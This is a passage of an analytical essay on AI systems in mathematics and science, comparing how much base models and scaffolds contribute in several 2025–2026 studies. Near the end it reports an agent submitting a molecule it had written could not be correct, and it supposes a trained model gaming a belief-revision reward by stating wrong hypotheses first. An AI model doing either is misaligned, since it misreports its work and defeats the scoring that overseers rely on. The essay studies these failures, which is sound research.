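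In August, a model resolved another conjecture by combining methods that people had already tried. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that a reputation for difficulty can keep experts and students away from a problem, and that he expects more "supposedly 'hard' problems having 'easy' solutions". The prompt for this proof, which OpenAI published, included some odd tricks that engineers have found to improve a model's work, so even a single prompt can contain some protocol.

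In November, *The 3-Uniform Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) disproved another assumption that computer scientists had relied on, about finding tightly connected groups in a network. The paper gives two proofs, both found using AI, and suggests that combinations of ideas like those in the proofs have eluded people but may be easier to find with AI.

Like these models, mathematicians work mostly by combining known tools, and much of their skill is in choosing the right ones from a literature that nobody can read in full. Some readers therefore underrate the models when they conclude that they are only recombining, and any proof can easily seem obvious once it exists. These cases show that the models have exceptional breadth and persistence, but they are weaker evidence that a model can build a new theory when the existing tools are not enough.

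### A nine-loop calculation in physics

Theoretical physics has no equivalent of Lean in everyday use, though some of its calculations come close to being checkable. A scattering amplitude is a quantity from which physicists compute how likely colliding particles are to scatter in a given way. They usually calculate it as a series,

$$A = A_0 + g^2A_1 + g^4A_2 + \cdots,$$

where g is the strength of the force and the term with A₉ is the nine-loop contribution. The work grows very steeply with each loop. Lance Dixon and his collaborators had reached eight loops in a simplified relative of the theory of the strong nuclear force.

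In September 2026 AI took on a nine-loop calculation that the physicist Matt von Hippel had set as a challenge. Von Hippel writes on his blog 4gravitons that the idea came from a June conference in Dixon's honour, where Anastasia Volovich called the calculation a benchmark for any "AI takeover". He does not think AI could have done it six months earlier, but he says he learned little from it about the bigger questions.

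Specialists had named the target before the attempt, and they knew a lot about what a correct answer must look like. For example, an amplitude has to simplify in a known way when two of the particles fly off in almost the same direction. Such conditions let people reject a wrong answer without repeating the calculation. The challenge was therefore a much harder test of carrying out a long technical project than of deciding what to calculate.

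An earlier case had far more supervision. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Anthropic Demonstrates AI's Capacity for Frontier Theoretical Physics* describes how Matthew Schwartz of Harvard guided Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation using only text prompts. The calculation took two weeks instead of the usual year, and used 36 million tokens and more than 110 drafts. Schwartz never edited a file, but an expert who reads drafts and asks for changes does much of the same job as Aletheia's verifier, and does it better.

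### A large search with a cheap check

A rough calculation shows what the protocol and the model each contribute. Suppose a proof requires 100 decisions in a row, a model makes each one correctly with the same probability, and a single mistake ruins the attempt.

| Chance of a correct decision | One attempt succeeds | At least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 5 million |
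| 95% | 0.6% | 99.7% |
| 99% | 37% | Almost certain |

The checker turns almost certain failure into almost certain success for the 95% model, but it hardly helps the 80% model, which gives it nothing correct to find. Real searches are more forgiving because a model can notice a mistake and go back, but even then, easy checking makes a good model much more useful and cannot make up for a poor one.

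A final yes or no also guides a search much less than a numerical score does. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved on the best known solutions to 23 of 67 problems. It could use scores to move from a mediocre packing to a slightly better one, but no such score shows whether a partial proof of the Riemann hypothesis can be completed. Proving smaller results helps, but a person or model has to judge which of them are useful for the full proof. The model apparently did this in the 3-SAT case, and Alpöge and the model did it together in the Riemann case.

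These results are therefore good evidence that the base models have become much better at finding long arguments. It is much less clear how far this improvement carries over to sciences with costly experiments, since a laboratory cannot run a thousand attempts to find the one that works.

They also don't test whether a model can choose a good question, because mathematicians had already stated all of the famous problems precisely. For the Riemann hypothesis, Mathlib even had a formal statement. A harder test would be to give a model a young field with no list of open problems and ask it for conjectures. Lean could check any proofs that followed, but mathematicians would still have to judge whether the conjectures were worth proving.

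## Experiments that vary model, scaffold and domain together

The Olympiad systems of 2024 and 2025 differed in model, scaffold and problems, so nobody can say exactly how much each change contributed. Running several models in several scaffolds on the same tasks makes it possible to separate the effects of model and scaffold. Ríos-García and colleagues did this in eight scientific domains, with more than 25,000 runs.

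They tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025, and GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They paired each model with two scaffolds. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and its next action as a single text, with tags separating them. In structured tool calling, the model names a tool and its inputs in a fixed format that software can read. All pairings had the same tools and task descriptions.

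### From three ions to fifteen

Four of the eight domains have low epistemic demand because they mainly require carrying out known steps: simulating materials, building a model of a molecule on a surface, training a program to predict a property of materials, and operating an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface with a very fine tip. Three require forming and testing hypotheses: identifying a molecule from its spectra, working out a hidden network of resistors from measurements, and identifying the metals in a solution. Planning the synthesis of a molecule falls in between.

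In five of the domains, the researchers also varied the task scope. The metal exercise has three versions with ten unknown samples each. The easiest has as few as three candidate ions, and a simple decision tree can identify them. The hardest has at least 15, and the agent has to plan tests that tell apart ions such as silver and mercury. The sample is limited, and each flame test, which shows what colour the sample turns a flame, uses a millilitre. An answer counts only if it lists exactly the right ions.

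These are the success rates with ReAct:

| Version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 60% | 6% | 16% |
| Middle | 46% | 2% | 0% |
| Hardest | 28% | 0% | 2% |

Each figure comes from 50 runs. Widening the scope cut the best model's success by more than half, and the other two models could hardly do even the easiest version.

### Measuring ability with item response theory

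To find out why the models differed, the researchers wrote multiple-choice questions for each domain, some testing knowledge and others reasoning. A plain percentage of correct answers treats easy and hard questions alike. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, instead estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. The probability that model j answers question i correctly is

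$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_j-b_i)}},$$

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If its ability is two units higher, the chance is 88% for a question with a = 1 and 98% for one with a = 2.

The estimates are rough because only three models were tested, far fewer than the usual number of test-takers in educational testing. Of the 20 reasoning questions about metals, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 14 correctly, GPT-OSS-120B 12 and GPT-4o 6. The method converted these scores into a gap of more than 5.3 units between the strongest and weakest models. The gap is probably real, but 20 questions are too few to determine its size precisely.

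The researchers then used these abilities to predict success on the full tasks. Leaving out two minor terms, their statistical model for the probability of success p is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_d + \kappa_d\,\theta^{K} + \rho_d\,\theta^{R} + \gamma_s + \tau_t.$$

Here θᴷ and θᴿ are the base model's knowledge and reasoning abilities, α is the general difficulty of domain d at a given scope, γ is the effect of scaffold s, and τ is the difficulty of the individual task. The factors κ and ρ let knowledge and reasoning matter more in some domains than in others.

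### What the 41.4% measures

In this statistical model, reasoning ability accounts for 41.4% of the explained variance, domain and scope for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. The scaffold's share was below 4% in all eight statistical models that Ríos-García and colleagues tried. They conclude that the base model determines performance and that better scaffolds alone cannot repair its weaknesses.

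The 41.4% is a share of the variance that the statistical model explains. It includes differences between domains as well as between the three base models, because each ability score belongs to one model in one domain. All three models answered 95% of the reasoning questions about molecular simulation correctly, but none got above 31% on those about spectra.

A more serious problem is that the formula has a single scaffold term for all three models. It can't represent a scaffold that suits one model and ruins another, which is what happened. Averaging the published scores over all 17 combinations of domain and scope gives:

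| Model | ReAct | Tool calling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4% | 32% |

GPT-OSS-120B was the worst of the three models in ReAct but beat GPT-4o with tool calling. On the surface-building task, it never succeeded in ReAct but always did with tool calling. Formatting errors are the likely reason. Malformed responses, such as those missing closing tags, affected 41% of its runs, compared with 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers deliberately added no way to repair these responses, but a practical scaffold would at least prompt the model to try again.

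The model accounts for 77% of the variance in these six averages, the scaffold for 5%, and the interaction between them for 18%. Despite the 1.5% figure, choosing the wrong scaffold could have eliminated nearly all of GPT-OSS-120B's performance.

### The range of models and scaffolds

The choice of models and scaffolds can also shift these shares a lot. Suppose three models score 30, 50 and 70 on average, and one scaffold adds 2 points while another takes 2 away. The variance between models is

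$$\frac{(-20)^2+0^2+20^2}{3} \approx 267,$$

and the variance between scaffolds is 2² = 4, so the model accounts for 98.5%. If the scaffolds add and subtract 15 points instead, their variance is 225 and the model's share falls to 54%, although the models are exactly as before. The share also falls if the models are more alike. With scores of 48, 50 and 52 and scaffold effects of 2 points, it is only 40%.

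Both scaffolds that Ríos-García and colleagues compared are generic. Neither includes a chemist's method for identifying metals, and the researchers left out planners, summaries and teams of agents. Chemistry students learn a set order of tests for this exercise, and a scaffold that enforced it would be a domain-specific protocol. We can therefore learn little from the 1.5% about the value of protocols like the ones in POPPER or the yeast laboratory.

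The study varied the amount of prescribed procedure in one place, the microscope task, but counted it as scope. The instructions specify every scan setting in the easiest version and state only the goal in the hardest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in every run of the easiest version. In the next version, it succeeded in 40% of runs with ReAct and in none with tool calling, and it failed every run of the two after that. Each version contains only one task, and the harder ones also require more and remove a helpful tool, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of instructions. Still, some of the 30.1% attributed to domain and scope may well be due to the protocol.

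### What agents did with their evidence

A correct answer can come from a lucky guess, so the researchers also examined the records of the ReAct runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments and so on, and linked the steps that depended on each other. A program then searched the resulting graphs for patterns. In 68% of runs, the agent gathered evidence it never used, and in 53% it stated a hypothesis it never tested. It revised a belief because evidence had refuted it in only 26% of runs.

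In one record, an agent retrieved 20 possible structures for an unknown molecule, including the correct one, and then guessed at structures without consulting the list. In another, an agent noticed that its proposed molecule should give a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measured spectrum showed three. It wrote that its proposal could not be correct and submitted it anyway.

The percentages need more care. A run counts if the pattern occurs anywhere in it, and agents in the metal exercise wrote 39 messages per run on average, so one unused lookup is enough. The figures for each model also complicate the picture:

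| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success with ReAct | 53% | 22% | 4% |
| Runs with unused evidence | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Runs with a belief revised after refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |

The most successful model left evidence unused most often, perhaps because it gathered more. Unused evidence alone is therefore a poor sign of bad science. Belief revision looks like a better measure, because ranking the models by it gives the same order as ranking them by success. This match fits poorly with the researchers' view that stronger models reason much as weaker ones do.

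Human experts agreed with 95.7% of a sample of Claude's labels, but agreement is easier when reviewing labels that have already been assigned. A passage in the appendix also gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a revision rate of 4%, while the appendix's table gives 41%. The general finding that agents often fail to test or revise their ideas is convincing, but I would not rely on the exact rates.

### Replaying part of an earlier run

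Ríos-García and colleagues tested whether the agents only needed a better start by replaying part of an earlier run on the same task and letting them continue from there. They used both successful and failed runs, and replayed either the first one or two steps or all but the last one or two.

When agents had to train a property predictor, replaying one or two successful steps was enough to raise the success rate. When they had to identify metals or molecules, early steps did not help, and the rate rose only when the replay contained nearly the whole solution. Replaying nearly complete failed runs reduced success to 12% or less on these identification tasks, while success on the predictor task stayed at 40% or more.

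The researchers treat the replays as an extreme form of scaffolding and conclude that scaffolds cannot fix the reasoning. But a replay gives the agent only part of the solution to one problem, not a method it can apply to many, as a protocol does. In the metal exercise, for example, the first two steps might be listing the reagents and the possible ions, which would not show the agent how to choose its tests. It is therefore unsurprising that the replays do not help, and a good written procedure still might.

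The failed replays are better evidence of a weakness in the models, because a careful chemist who took over a colleague's muddled notes would recheck them. In the metal exercise, however, a lack of sample is another possible cause, because the software carried out the replayed actions again and a failed run may have used up much of the sample before the agent took over.

### Newer models in molecular simulation

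All three models are now well behind the best ones. *MDGYM* (Kumar, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison of models and scaffolds with newer systems. Its 200 problems concern molecular dynamics, which computes how atoms move under the forces between them. An agent might have to simulate a polymer and report its density. It solves a problem only if every value it reports is close enough to an expert's. Five human evaluators reproduced all 95 values they were given to check. N. M. Anoop Krishnan worked on both this study and the earlier one, so the repetition isn't fully independent.

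| Model | Claude Code | Codex | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.0% | 31.0% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.0% | 31.0% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16.0% | 15.5% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 4.0% | 4.0% | 5.0% |

The model explains 16.4% of the variance in scores on individual problems, the scaffold 0.14% and their interaction 0.98%. Most of the rest comes from differences between problems and from chance. These percentages are shares of the total variance, so they aren't directly comparable with the 41.4%. The model accounts for about 94% of the variance that model, scaffold and interaction explain together.

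That share depends heavily on including Qwen 3.8 27B, a much smaller model that solved almost nothing in any scaffold. Among the six success rates of the two strongest models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the model, the scaffold and the interaction each account for roughly a third of the variance. Some of these differences are probably chance, since each pairing ran only once on the full set. The scaffold still matters when choosing between these two models for this work, because Opus had its highest success rate in OpenHands and GPT-5.5 had its lowest there.

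Kumar and colleagues also ran eight models on 50 of the harder problems. Changing the scaffold changed the share of problems solved by at most 6 percentage points for any proprietary model. But no combination of model and scaffold solved more than 16% of these problems, which left little room for a difference. On the easy problems in the full set, the gap between scaffolds ranged from 3 to 22 points, depending on the model.

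A smaller experiment provides more evidence about prescribed steps. The researchers gave two models the output of correct simulations for 50 problems and asked them only to calculate the final values.

| Model | Whole task | Calculation only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44% | 72% |

When the simulation was already done, the difference between the models disappeared. This is consistent with the idea that a tight protocol can make up for a weaker model, but people had also supplied most of the work.

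The models answered 80% to 90% of the questions about molecular simulation correctly, so a lack of textbook knowledge does not explain their failures. Even the best pairing solved only 30% of the hard problems. In 22% of Claude Opus 4.8's failures and 38% of GPT-5.5's, the agent took its answer from a run without any error message and did not notice that the simulation was physically wrong or that it had analysed the simulation wrongly. This resembles the older models' neglect of evidence, but Kumar and colleagues did not repeat the analysis of hypotheses and revisions.

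### Worlds with invented laws

A model may also succeed at a known scientific exercise because it remembers the answer. ARIA, a British agency that funds research, tried to rule this out in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026). It built five simulated worlds, each with about five hidden rules that don't hold on Earth. The worlds imitate chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and a system of causes and effects. An agent has to discover the rules by experimenting with three to six simulated instruments.

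Every model used the same scaffold, called Albert. After an initial exploration, one agent proposes hypotheses and experiments, another chooses which to test, and a third carries out the experiment. A further agent summarises the records when they get too long. The cycle repeats until the agent that chooses the tests submits a theory or 24 hours have passed.

Scores rose considerably from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The scaffold did not change, so the improvement came from the models. It varied widely by domain, and neither newer model was better in all of them. GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found only two. In the causal world, Flash found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics.

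The scores are also somewhat generous. ARIA counted each model's best of three runs in each world and did not penalise wrong rules, so an agent could gain by submitting a long list of guesses. Other language models graded the submissions, though people checked many of the results.

ARIA tested changes to the scaffold on a different problem, mixing 40 compounds to get the best material in as few experiments as possible. It let some agents write and run code, gave others a memory of strategies from earlier runs, and gave a third group both. Across 50 runs of each pairing of model and scaffold, these additions brought "surprisingly little automatic benefit". Writing code sometimes gave the agent a useful optimiser, but sometimes led to hours of debugging. The shared memory in *The Agentic Scientist* had saved time, but it likewise hadn't clearly improved the final result.

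All the versions kept Albert's division into roles, so we can't tell from the experiment whether those roles help. Optimising a mixture is also a different task from discovering a law. Memory and code might be more useful in the worlds with hidden rules, where an agent has to keep track of what it has already ruled out.

### A case where the scaffold mattered more

The main evidence on the other side comes from programming and data analysis. In *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 improved the scaffold of a weaker model, GPT-5-mini. Opus read the records of about 20 practice tasks, worked out why the weaker model had failed or succeeded, and rewrote its instructions, tools and memory. GPT-5-mini then averaged 66.2 on 13 sets of new tasks, compared with 60.1 using the best scaffold designed by people and 60.6 using the best other automatic method.

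This gain is very unlikely to be due to chance, but little of it came from repairing software. On the two software projects, the new scaffold solved only four more of 266 problems than the best human-designed one. The gains were larger in data analysis and mathematics. The human-designed scaffolds were general prompting methods, such as asking the model to criticise its own answer, rather than specialised tools for each field.

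Some improvements corrected misunderstandings about the test without making the model a better programmer. Agents often saved their changes in a way that left the grader with an empty file, and a rule to check for this raised the pass rate by over 2%.

The result also makes the model's contribution harder to separate from the scaffold's, because a model wrote the scaffold. When GPT-5-mini did the rewriting instead, its scaffolds no longer beat the human-designed ones in most fields. A better model can therefore improve results by writing better procedures as well as by following them. The method still helped when Opus 4.5 both wrote the scaffold and followed it, so the benefit didn't come only from a strong model instructing a weak one.

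Hao and colleagues compare five existing scaffolds, all using GPT-4o, on 300 software faults. Of these, 184 were repaired by at least one scaffold and only 52 by all five, while the best scaffold repaired 147. They conclude that the model could have repaired the other 37 of those 184 faults and that the best scaffold prevented it from doing so.

Repeated runs of a single scaffold also solve different problems, so finding that two scaffolds solve different problems doesn't show that the scaffold made the difference. Kumar and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 in Claude Code three times on the same 50 problems. It solved 8, 7 and 7, and it solved 10 of the problems in some runs but not others. The three runs together therefore solved between 11 and 14 problems, compared with 8 in the best run.

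A simple example gives nearly the same overlap as the five scaffolds. Suppose they were identical, and that GPT-4o always repaired 48 of the faults, repaired another 141 half the time and never repaired the rest. Five runs would then be expected to repair

$$48 + 141\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2^5}\right) \approx 185$$

faults between them, and about 52 would be repaired every time. Each run would repair about 118. Four of the real scaffolds repaired between 102 and 119, which is not far from this.

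The best scaffold is the exception, because its 147 repairs are far more than chance would give in this example. The gap of 15 percentage points between the best and worst scaffolds is good evidence that scaffolds can matter a lot for a given model. Hao and colleagues don't report how much computation each scaffold used, so extra attempts may explain some of the gap. Running each scaffold five times with the same computing budget would show how many of the 37 faults needed a different scaffold.

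### Training the model instead

If the base model causes the failures to use evidence and revise beliefs, training is a more direct remedy than another scaffold. Ríos-García and colleagues propose training the reasoning itself, and their simulated tasks could provide both the training problems and the scores. Researchers can easily separate the effect of this training from that of the scaffold by running the model in the same scaffold before and after training.

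A model rewarded for revising its beliefs might learn to state a wrong hypothesis first and then correct it, which would earn it more reward without improving its science. Researchers could help detect this by testing the trained model on domains it had not practised and scoring only whether its conclusions were right.
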